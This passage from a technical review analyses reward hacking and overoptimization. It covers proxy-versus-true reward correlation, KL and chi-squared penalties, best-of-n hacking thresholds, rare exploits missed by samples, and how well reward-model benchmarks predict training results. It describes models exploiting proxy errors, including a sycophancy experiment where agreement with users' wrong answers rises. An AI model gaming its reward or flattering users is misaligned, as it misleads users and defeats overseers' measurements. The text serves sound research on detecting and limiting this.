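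Dandapanthula and colleagues found the same thing in a language model when they tested sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user. The model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer, and the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user, judged its answers. They allowed only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, so they could calculate the tilted policy exactly. The error rate rose from 3.1% to 37.7% at β = 4.

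When a question has only two possible outputs and the judge prefers the wrong one, the correlation is exactly −1 at every β. If the wrong answer has probability p and the judge scores it higher by δ, the covariance is −p(1 − p)δ. This is −0.03δ at p = 3.1% and −0.25δ at p = 50%, so the harm per unit of β grows more than eightfold with no change in the correlation.

The covariance also depends on the proxy's units. Doubling every proxy reward doubles the covariance but has the same effect as doubling β. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) similarly notes that rescaling the best prediction of the true reward from several proxies changes the size of the initial gain.

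Measuring optimization by KL divergence removes this dependence. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the approximation KL ≈ ½β² × Var₀(P) for small β. Substituting it into the first-step formula gives

gain in true reward ≈ ρ × σT × √(2 KL),

where the correlation ρ and the standard deviation σT are both under the base policy. Here the correlation does affect the size of the gain, and the proxy's scale drops out. For jointly normal rewards the formula is exact at any distance. For other distributions it describes only the beginning of the curve.

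### When a policy acts over many steps

Tilting assumes that training can raise the probability of any output separately. Over many steps, the environment often prevents a policy from visiting one state more often without also visiting others more often. Suppose an agent chooses once between left and right. If it goes left, it divides its time equally between states B and D. If it goes right, it divides its time equally between C and E. The base policy picks each side half of the time, so it visits all four states equally often, and the correlation over those states is +0.6.

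Yet any optimization of the proxy lowers the true reward. The mean proxy reward is 2 on the left and 3 on the right, while the mean true reward is 3 on the left and 2 on the right. Training moves the policy to the right, so the true reward falls from 2.5 to 2. The state correlation compares B with E and C with D, but no policy can visit one state in either pair more often by visiting the other less.

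Randomness in the environment imposes a similar limit. Tilting whole trajectories would raise the probability of lucky ones, but a policy can only change how often it takes an action, not how likely that action is to turn out well.

A version of the identity still holds if we replace immediate rewards with long-run values, meaning the expected discounted total reward from taking an action and then following the current policy. The policy gradient theorem gives the change in true return from a small update that tilts the action probabilities in each state by long-run proxy value. This change is the covariance between the actions' long-run proxy and true values, calculated within each state and averaged over the states the policy visits. In the left-or-right example this covariance is −0.25, which has the correct sign.

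*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same restriction geometrically for larger moves, where the path has to turn at the faces of the solid of attainable occupancy measures. Both the preprint and the published version use a parameter like β. This can be a bonus for random behaviour that shrinks during training, or a rule that makes each action's probability grow exponentially with its long-run value. True return dropped less for agents that discounted the future more heavily, though heavier discounting also changes the task.

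### Overoptimization curves in language models

The best-known measurements of such paths come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how the true reward changes as optimization against a learned reward model gets stronger. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so Gao et al. used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of this "gold" model's comparisons between pairs of responses. They then optimized GPT-3 language models against the proxies, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

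In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and with the initial gold score set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d).

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their curves turned down later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The other curve returns to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. If the forms hold, a policy can be well past its best point and still score higher than it did before training.

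Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000, which is stronger support than a good fit to existing data. Their form for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, where they say it probably fails, so we can't use it to test the formula for the first step.

They also considered whether the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise. If the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed, the gold score must keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. This is the straight-line case above, so the observed decline rules it out. They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, where the proxy's relation to the gold score weakens.

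KL divergence was a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in gold score, and KL can also grow through policy changes that affect neither reward. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore not be safe for another.

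These experiments used one family of language models and a gold standard that was itself a reward model, so they don't capture mistakes that human judges would make. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended them to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but their formula for best-of-n, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so the existence of a peak is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

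Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and used them to study best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, and exponential tilting, which they computed by reweighting the responses. The peak gain grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, would raise the peak by only 40%. The fitted curves also include a constant, and for the smallest proxy log M fitted about as well as √log M.

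The paper's theoretical model assumes independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. The gain at a KL divergence of K is then at most σ√(2K), which is the first-step formula with a correlation of 1. The data impose a second limit, which implies that the useful amount of optimization grows only with log M. The model explains why gains stop growing, but it doesn't require the true reward to fall afterwards, so a steep decline still has to be explained by the proxy's errors.

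### The hacking threshold

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the turning point. For a method with one setting that raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence, the *hacking threshold* is the largest value of the setting beyond which the true reward is always lower than at that value. In the six-state path, it is β = 0.56. This standard is stricter than Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, under which hacking starts only at β = 0.92, where the policy becomes worse than the base policy.

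At the threshold, the derivative of the mean true reward is zero, so for a tilted policy the covariance is zero. Best-of-n has a similar condition because it is also an exponential tilt. Let u be an output's proxy percentile under the base policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest of n draws has density n u^(n−1), which is proportional to e^((n−1) log u), so log u replaces the proxy and n − 1 replaces β. The best-of-n threshold is therefore where the covariance between log u and the true reward reaches zero.

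Khalaf and colleagues use a toy true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the proxy percentile. This reward rises until u is about 0.92, then falls to zero at u = 1. Under best-of-n, the expected true reward is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). If the reward is scaled so that the best output scores 1, its expected value is 0.19 for a single draw, peaks at 0.68 when n is 12 or 13, and falls to 0.32 at n = 80. It drops below the single-draw value only when n exceeds 156.

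They also state a theorem that, as optimization gets stronger, the expected true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The main condition is that stronger optimization always shifts probability towards higher proxy rewards, which holds for both tilting and best-of-n. Beyond that, the true reward only has to be bounded and non-negative.

That claim is too general. If the example has a seventh state, with a proxy reward of 12, a true reward of 10 and a base probability of one in a billion, the mean true reward still rises to about 2.55 and falls to about −5.6, but then it climbs again, reaching 8.4 at β = 4. The curve turns twice, even though the example would satisfy the theorem's conditions after adding a constant to make all the true rewards non-negative. A single turn does follow if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy increases,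 as in the toy case.

The paper sorts possible curves into four types: steady improvement, rise then fall, fall then rise, and steady decline. Its test uses the slope of the true reward at the very bottom and the very top of the proxy ranking. This can mislead because optimization starts from the base policy, not from the lowest-ranked outputs. If the true reward rises over the bottom tenth of the ranking and falls over the rest, the test predicts a rise and then a fall, but best-of-n lowers the true reward from the first extra draw. The covariance at n = 1 correctly predicts this immediate decline.

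In their experiments with learned proxies, Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. An established reward model supplied the true scores. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preference labels from that model, with or without random errors in a quarter of the labels. Hacking was more pronounced when the labels were noisy and when there were fewer of them. For some proxies, the true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all. For others, it stayed flat or fell at small n and then rose at large n.

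Individual prompts can be even less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", Gao and colleagues show the best-of-n answers from one set of draws. The best of 10 was a sponge (gold score 0.48), the best of 100 described a tornado (−0.34), and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole (0.55). The smooth curves appear only after averaging over many questions.

### Measuring at several strengths

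A designer can settle the disagreement for a given proxy by measuring the true reward at several optimization strengths, from the base policy up to the strongest they intend to use. At each strength, the mean true reward directly gives a point on the curve of true reward against optimization, and the covariance between the proxy and true rewards shows whether a little more optimization would help.

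For a language model, the designer can do this without training several policies, by varying n in best-of-n sampling or by using soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy). Khalaf and colleagues also propose *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of responses and keeps the best. When the proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the tilted policy's at the same mean proxy reward. Their tuning procedure, HedgeTune, estimates the threshold from a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. All these methods reuse the base policy's outputs, so they work only to the extent that those outputs include the behavior training would find. For a policy that acts over many steps, or a language model trained by reinforcement learning, the more direct test is to save checkpoints during training and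 label what each one does.

Detecting a large drop can take few labels. In the six-state example, the mean true reward falls by 0.88 between β = 0.5 and β = 1, and about 70 independent labels at each strength would make that difference twice its standard error. Distinguishing β = 0.5 from β = 0.6 would take an enormous number of labels, but the choice hardly matters because the two policies have almost the same true reward.

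The measurements need to use the same optimization method as the final run, since very different policies can have the same KL divergence. They also need to include the final run's optimization strength, because a curve with one peak in the measured range can turn again outside it.

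## Second disagreement: what a sample says about states it rarely contains

Measuring the correlation at several optimization strengths requires samples from policies that have moved away from the base policy. A designer who has only base-policy samples would like to use them to anticipate an exploit that the base policy seldom reaches.

In the six-state example, an exploit that accounts for one in a thousand of the base policy's visits lowers the correlation only from +0.80 to +0.76. Hardly anyone would take this drop as a warning, yet strong optimization then ends with a mean true reward below −5. So even an exact correlation can look safe when there is a rare exploit, and a finite sample may not include the exploit at all.

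### Missing a rare state

If each observation independently has probability p of landing on the exploit, a sample of n observations misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 37%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once, the designer needs about 3/p observations, or 3,000 here. If a sample of n observations contains no exploit, the designer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only exploits with a probability above about 3/n.

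A confidence interval doesn't correct for an exploit that is missing from the sample. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the correlation from labelled base-policy samples, computing an interval with Fisher's z-transformation (a standard method for correlations), and using its lower end as a cautious estimate. A sample of 1,000 that misses the exploit gives a correlation of about 0.80 and a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.82, which excludes the true value of 0.76. The error can be far larger. If the exploit had a proxy reward of 80 and a true reward of −60, the true correlation would be −0.47, but 37% of samples would still give an interval close to 0.78 to 0.82.

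A sample is more likely to miss a rare exploit when many of its states come from the same episode, because those states are not independent. Suppose that episodes last 100 steps and that an agent which enters the exploit stays there for 50. An exploit that accounts for 0.1% of all visits then occurs in only one episode in 500, so a sample of 1,000 states from ten complete episodes has a 98% chance of missing it. Taking one random state from each of 1,000 episodes lowers that chance to 37%.

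### Importance weighting

*Importance weighting* estimates averages under a target policy μ from samples of the base policy ν. It weights each observation by the ratio L = μ/ν, as in the earlier calculation of the expert's true return.

If a few observations carry most of the weight, the estimate is about as unreliable as one from a very small sample. The *effective sample size* expresses this as

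n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

It equals n if all weights are the same and is close to 1 if a single weight dominates. Under the base policy, the mean of L is 1 and the mean of L² is Σ μ²/ν = 1 + χ². In a large sample, the numerator is therefore about n² and the denominator about n(1 + χ²), so

n_eff ≈ n / (1 + χ²).

This is a rule of thumb, because the precision of an estimate also depends on how the reward varies with the weights.

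If the base policy visits the exploit 0.1% of the time and the optimized policy spends 90% of its time there, the optimized policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy is 809. A thousand base samples are worth about 1.2 samples from the optimized policy. The table shows what a designer would calculate from 1,000 base samples, depending on how many exploits they contain. It assumes the other five states appear equally often and divides each weighted total by the sum of the weights, as is common. The optimized policy's actual true return is −5.2.

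| Exploits in the sample | Probability | Correlation | Estimated return of the optimized policy | n_eff from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.80 | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.76 | −5.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.72 | −5.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.68 | −5.7 | 3.2 |

Importance weighting detects the harm whenever the sample contains at least one exploit, while the correlation stays high in every row. In the first row, however, the importance-weighted estimate is wrong by more than 7 points, even though the effective sample size is as high as possible because all the weights in the sample are equal. So although a low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, a high one doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. One check is to average the weights. The average should be about 1, but in the first row it is only 0.1, which shows that 90% of the optimized policy's behaviour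 is missing from the sample.

### How far best-of-n moves

For best-of-n sampling, a designer can calculate the loss of effective sample size in advance. If the proxy scores are continuous, the ratio L is n u^(n−1), the density given earlier for the best draw's proxy percentile u, so

1 + χ² = ∫₀¹ n² u^(2n−2) du = n² / (2n − 1).

Hence χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1, which is about 7.3 for n = 16. A thousand base samples are then equivalent to about 121 samples from best-of-16, about 20 from best-of-100, and only 2 from best-of-1,000. For large n, the effective sample size is close to 2,000/n.

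*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the same expression, written as (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), as an upper bound that doesn't require continuous scores. With tied scores the divergence can be much smaller, so the formula can make a sample look less useful than it is. If the base policy in the six-state example visits the exploit 1% of the time, the bound at n = 230 is 114, while the actual divergence is about 80. As n grows further, the bound keeps rising, but the actual value levels off at 99 because best-of-n can at most return the exploit every time. Numerical examples in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) show a similar levelling-off for the KL divergence.

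To study best-of-16 without weighting, the designer could divide 1,000 base samples into 62 groups of 16, with 8 left over, and keep the output with the highest proxy score from each group. This gives about half as many effective samples as weighting, but it needs only 62 true-reward labels instead of 1,000. Since labels usually cost far more than proxy scores, direct selection is often the better choice.

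### When low error guarantees low regret

A designer might hope that a small enough error under the base policy would make these calculations unnecessary. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, examine this question for a language model that answers a single prompt. They measure a reward model by its mean squared error under the base policy,

ε² = E₀[(P − T)²],

and ask how much true reward is lost compared with some better policy π*, a loss they call regret.

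If we fit the true reward with the best linear function of the proxy, the mean squared error is (1 − ρ²)σT², where ρ is their correlation and σT² is the variance of the true reward. In the six-state example without visits to the exploit, this is 0.36 × 2 = 0.72.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean absolute error under any other policy π is at most

ε √(1 + χ²(π‖π₀)).

For best-of-16 with continuous scores, the factor is √8.26 ≈ 2.9, so a typical error of 0.1 under the base policy can grow to at most 0.29 after selection. If π earns at least as much proxy reward as π*, its regret is at most the mean error under π* plus the mean error under π. The designer can choose a π* that the base policy covers well, but training determines π, and ε does not constrain how well the base policy covers it.

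Without a penalty, therefore, no nonzero error is small enough for every problem. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proxy is perfect except for one output, which has a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and gets a proxy reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The mean squared error ε² is then 0.0001, so ε is only 0.01. A policy that maximizes the proxy may still produce that output every time and get a true reward of 0 when as much as 1 was possible.

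In a fixed problem, a small enough error does limit the regret from maximizing the proxy. No single output can contribute more than ε² to the average squared error, so |P − T| is at most ε/√p for an output with base probability p. If every output has a base probability of at least p_min, the regret is at most 2ε/√p_min. With p_min = 0.1%, ε must be below about 0.0016 for this bound to guarantee regret below 0.1. For long text, p_min is so small that the bound has no practical use.

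For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that regret is at most, up to a constant factor,

R C* log(R/ε)/n + ε√n,

once n is large enough. R is the upper end of the reward range, and C* is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of π* from the base policy. The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger set of draws is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because it is also more likely to contain a response that the proxy badly overrates. In the example with ε = 0.01, ε√n reaches 1 at n = 10,000, where the chance of drawing the bad output at least once is 63%. They also construct problems where the loss really does grow roughly as ε√n, so this term isn't just a weakness of the proof. Even with the best choice of n, the regret of best-of-n can be of order ε^(2/3), which for small ε is much larger than ε.

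A chi-squared penalty gives a stronger guarantee. If its strength suits the problem, regret is at most a constant times ε√C*, which depends on the coverage of π* but not on which policy unrestricted optimization would have reached. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, since for any method there are problems where the regret is at least ¼ε√C*. With ε = 0.01 and C* = 10,000, this lower bound is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. So even with the best possible penalty, a small error under the base policy doesn't guarantee low regret relative to a policy that the base policy covers badly.

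The penalty works because it limits how fast a rare output can gain weight. Let c be its strength, multiplying half the chi-squared divergence. The best policy then multiplies each output's base probability by

max(0, (P − λ)/c),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This factor grows linearly with the proxy reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the six-state example with a 0.1% exploit, c = 0.61 gives a policy with a mean true reward of 3.24 that visits the exploit 1% of the time. The policies with a KL penalty never do better than 2.55. But the strength still matters: at c = 0.024, the exploit's share is 17% and the mean true reward is 1.47, below the base policy's 1.99.

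Huang and colleagues turned this penalty into a sampling method and compared it with best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. As they drew more responses, accuracy with best-of-n first rose and then fell, but their method did not show this decline.

These guarantees show how much harm a given error ε can do after optimization, but they take ε as known. In practice, anyone applying them has to estimate it. In the example above, a sample that misses the bad output would give an estimate of zero, and with 1,000 base samples, that would happen 90% of the time.

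### Weight on unseen state-action pairs

Liu and colleagues measured how much time trained policies spend on state-action pairs that the base policy never visits. The correlation does not constrain the true reward on those pairs.

Liu and colleagues compared their own max-min methods, which train against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, with Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), which Laidlaw and colleagues developed. ORPO maximizes the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ², where χ² compares the occupancy measures of the trained and base policies. A neural network called a discriminator learns to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart, and its output estimates L. ORPO normally updates this network only a few times per training step, so Liu and colleagues also tested a version with a more thoroughly trained discriminator.

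The table gives the share of the trained policy's occupancy that falls on pairs unseen under the base policy. The two tasks are the traffic simulator and a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler.

| Method | Traffic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 0.038% | 0.025% |
| ORPO, better-trained discriminator | 0.018% | 0.003% |
| Max-min | 0 | 0.001% |
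| Max-min, linear rewards | 0 | not tested |

These shares are small, but whether they are harmless depends on the rewards of the unseen pairs, which the correlation doesn't measure. At a share of 0.025%, the unseen pairs would lower the return by one standard deviation of the base policy's true reward only if their average reward were 4,000 standard deviations below the base policy's mean. A reward that low would require a catastrophe, such as a fatal collision in a task where most differences in reward concern comfort.

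The results also depend heavily on the assumed correlation, which affects the strength of the penalty. When Liu and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 0.9, ORPO's unseen share in the tomato task ranged from 0.15% to 3.2%, and the max-min method's ranged from 0.001% to about 1%. At 3.2%, the return falls by one standard deviation if the average reward in the unseen states is 31 standard deviations below the mean.

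In the tomato task, "unseen" means absent from 1,000 sampled trajectories, so some unseen pairs may be rare under the base policy rather than impossible. In the other tasks, Liu and colleagues counted a pair as unseen if the discriminator's output was infinite. They found no such pairs in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but they warn that the discriminator may have been undertrained or unable to recognise rare events, so a count of zero is weaker evidence than it seems that there are none. Their convergence proof also assumes that the base policy gives every pair at least some minimum weight, which excludes pairs the base policy never visits, where the correlation provides no information.

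### Staying close to the sampled distribution

One remedy is to keep the trained policy where the sample is informative. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a policy π visits only state-action pairs that the base policy π₀ also visits, and the base-policy correlation ρ is positive, then

[J(π, T) − J(π₀, T)]/σT ≥ (1/ρ) × { [J(π, P) − J(π₀, P)]/σP − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) }.

The right-hand side is the lower bound L(π) from the discussion of expert demonstrations. It compares the gain in proxy return with the largest loss that the unexplained part of the proxy could hide at that distance.

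For a move from the base policy to the expert in the six-state example, χ² is 1.5 and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.58. The actual gain is 1.5. For the move to the optimized policy with a 0.1% exploit, the theorem guarantees only that the true return won't fall by more than 28 points, though the largest possible fall in this environment is 8. A designer who knows that χ² is 809 therefore won't be falsely reassured by the bound, but one who estimates χ² from a sample that misses the exploit won't know its true value.

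This approach gives up some improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues show that there are problems where a policy beats the base policy under both rewards and visits only familiar state-action pairs, yet no policy has a lower bound above zero. In their experiments, the loss varied greatly between tasks. They compared two improvements over the base policy, one from training on the proxy with a chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy and one from training on the true reward. The first was 84% of the second in traffic, 86% in glucose control, and only 11% in the pandemic task. They picked the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, so a designer without access to the true reward should expect to do somewhat worse.

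Staying close also doesn't correct mistakes in familiar states, such as the reversed ranking of D and E. If the unvisited sixth state had a true reward of +10 instead of −6, the penalty would keep the policy away from the best state.

### Looking for exploits on purpose

Another remedy is to sample suspected exploits directly. If the designer of the six-state environment suspects that the sixth state is an exploit, labeling it once is enough to find its true reward of −6, without relying on a theorem about coverage.

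Adding exploit samples to the correlation is less informative than reporting the exploit's proxy and true rewards, along with an estimate of how easily training could reach it. If 100 of 1,000 observations are exploits, the correlation is −0.47, but this number mostly reflects how many exploits the designer chose to include. Reweighting the sample to match the base policy brings the correlation back to 0.76, which no longer gives any warning of the exploit.

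The main limitation is that someone has to suspect the exploit first. The proxy can help reveal exploits nobody suspects, because training moves towards outputs with high proxy rewards. A designer can draw 10,000 outputs from the base policy, score them all with the proxy and label only the ten with the highest scores. In the six-state example with a 0.1% exploit, the sample almost certainly contains exploits, and they rank first. If the designer chose outputs to label at random, they would need about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of finding one.

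This search needs many proxy evaluations but few labels. It misses exploits that are too rare for the base policy to produce in any sample of practical size, though a long training run may reach them by many small steps. It also works less well for policies that act over many steps, since the harm may come from a long sequence of actions that each look ordinary. To block an on-ramp, for example, a car must stand still for much longer than a human driver would.

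### Mixing distributions

A designer can also draw part of the sample from another policy, such as an early checkpoint of the policy in training. If a fraction α of the observations comes from a target policy μ and the rest from the base policy, each state's probability under the mixture is at least α times its probability under μ. The ratio of μ to the mixture is therefore at most 1/α, and the chi-squared divergence is at most 1/α − 1. By the rule above, n mixed samples are equivalent to at least about αn samples from μ, however much μ differs from the base policy.

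In the 0.1% example, 1,000 samples drawn equally from the base policy and the optimized policy are equivalent to about 550 from either one alone. The same number from the base policy alone was equivalent to 1.2 from the optimized policy. Precision about the base policy falls by a little less than half, a small loss given that the designer can now measure both policies. The designer should reweight the sample to estimate each policy's true return separately, since the pooled correlation changes with α.

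The larger burden is getting the second policy, which needs some training on the proxy, and labelling the states it visits with the true reward. Running a half-trained policy is easy in a simulator, but on real roads or real patients it may cause the harm the measurement was meant to prevent. Gleave and colleagues avoided training on the proxy by mixing random and expert behaviour.

A mixture covers only the policies that went into it, so it can still miss an exploit that appears only with further training. Adding some uniformly drawn states would fix this in the six-state example, because a 10% share gives every state a weight of at least 1.7%. For text, however, almost all of the added states would be gibberish.

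## Third disagreement: which measurements predict the outcome of training

A bound on regret describes the worst case, but a designer choosing between reward models also wants to know what usually happens. Most of the evidence on this comes from language models. Developers score reward models on a fixed set of test responses and then use some of the models for best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, so researchers can check whether the models with higher scores gave better results.

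### Pairwise accuracy as a relative of correlation

A test set for reward models, or *benchmark*, contains prompts, each with two or more responses and a label for which response is better. *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used benchmark, pairs responses where one is worse for a subtle but verifiable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. The usual score is *accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher reward.

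Accuracy is a rank-based relative of correlation. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau equals 2 × accuracy − 1. If the proxy and true rewards have a joint normal distribution and the pairs are independent draws from it, accuracy also determines the Pearson correlation:

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

A correlation of 0.8 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 80%, and a correlation of zero to 50%.

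Accuracy is even less sensitive to a rare exploit than correlation is, because every pair counts equally. In the six-state example, an exploit that accounts for 0.1% of the base policy's visits lowers accuracy only from 80% to 79.8%. Making the exploit's rewards ten times as extreme turned the correlation negative, but it would leave accuracy at 79.8%.

The source of the test responses corresponds to the measurement distribution. Most benchmarks collect responses from many language models, so they cover a broad range of plausible text. Sampling responses from the model that training will start from gives a base-policy measurement instead. In the original six-state example, accuracy over pairs of different states is 53% under uniform weights, 80% under the base policy, 0% under the expert and 3% under the optimized policy.

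### Where fixed test sets have predicted well

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report the strongest relation. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, drawn mainly from a pool of 20 language models. They scored 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each one to pick the best of 16 responses to each question from seven other test suites. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model fine-tuned on example responses. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average score of the responses it picked.

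Best-of-16 is an easy case to predict, because it chooses among the base policy's own responses using only their order, and accuracy also measures only order. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Malik and colleagues also generated the 16 responses with stronger language models, but more of those responses were correct, so the reward model's choice mattered less.

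Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes as the outcome in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model. Each reward model scored 16 of Llama's own responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses, to train each copy to prefer the top-scoring response to another of the 16. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models without knowing which model had written which response.

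Accuracy on 16,038 pairs of responses predicted these votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. The responses came from 20 well-known chatbots, and other users of the site had compared each pair earlier. Because there were only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures on the same nine outcomes, so the highest correlation is probably somewhat inflated.

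For the same nine reward models, scores on *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the votes. But Frick and colleagues had chosen popular reward models that did well on that benchmark, which restricted the range of scores. *RewardBench* may still separate good reward models from bad ones even if it can't rank the best ones.

They also used each reward model to rank the 20 chatbots and compared its ranking with the human one. The rank correlation had almost no relation to the votes after training. Like the correlation across policies in the six-state example, this measure treats each chatbot as one observation, so it averages away the errors on individual responses that training can exploit.

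*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models reflect individual users' preferences. It claims that its scores correlate significantly more strongly than those of other benchmarks with the results of both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

### When reinforcement learning reverses the ranking

Malik and colleagues also trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Developers usually build a reward model by retraining an existing language model to output scores. Most of these 17 started from Tulu itself, but three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different descendant of the same original model. Two of the reward models that started from Tulu were trained only on preferences from a different set of prompts.

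The table gives the range of scores in each group. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on the tasks in the last column. The best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Tulu, with matching prompts | 9 | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| From Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6–42 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
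| From Llama | 3 | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| From Tulu, with other prompts | 2 | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking from 16 responses, but PPO with them hardly improved the policy. One of them was trained on the same preference data and with the same settings as two Tulu-based reward models. PPO with it produced a policy that scored 56.4, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 with the Tulu-based models. So the language model that a reward model is built from matters even when the data are the same, although the reason is unclear from these runs.

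Across all 17 runs, the benchmark score has a correlation of +0.72 with the PPO result. Excluding the three deliberately poor reward models changes that correlation to −0.72, but the benchmark score's correlation with best-of-16 results is still about +0.65. So how well a benchmark seems to predict training depends on which reward models are in the sample.

The benchmark scores of the nine reward models in the first row span almost 20 points, but the scores after PPO span only 1.2. The benchmark is therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models but not for choosing between decent ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train a reward model from their own language model, using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

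There are at least three possible reasons why a measurement might poorly predict the outcome of reinforcement learning. The test responses may differ from the ones the policy produces. The reward model may give the policy's responses rewards that are too similar for the policy to learn quickly. Or the reward model may do well on average but make rare errors that the policy learns to exploit during training.

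### Testing on the policy's own responses

If the wrong response distribution is the problem, then measurements on the policy's own responses should predict the outcome of training better. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* with ten reward models trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct, each with a different share of its preference labels reversed. Each reward model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations. They optimized the same Llama model using best-of-n and using PPO with no KL penalty. They scored each proxy by the gain in true reward from optimizing the proxy, as a share of the gain from optimizing the true reward directly.

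They first measured accuracy on the responses in *RewardBench*, which come from various models. This accuracy had a rank correlation with the outcome of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. When they used responses from the base policy, a Llama model, the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose to 0.65 for PPO, though the rise for PPO was smaller than its standard deviation.

The quality of the responses had more effect than their source. For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive when the better response in each pair was middling and the worse one was poor. For PPO, it was most predictive when the better response was near the top and the worse one was middling. The PPO result fits the argument for expert data, since strong optimization concentrates on responses near the top.

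The choice of prompts also affects how well accuracy predicts results. Wen and colleagues split the test by subject and found that best-of-n results in mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.29 with accuracy on chat prompts. Under PPO, the correlation between results in mathematics and accuracy on mathematics prompts was only 0.15.

The choice of statistic made much less difference. With five responses per prompt, replacing accuracy with the Pearson correlation strengthened the relation to the outcome from 0.656 to 0.663 for best-of-n and from 0.671 to 0.685 for PPO. With two responses per prompt, accuracy's relation to the outcome was 0.635 for best-of-n and 0.642 for PPO.

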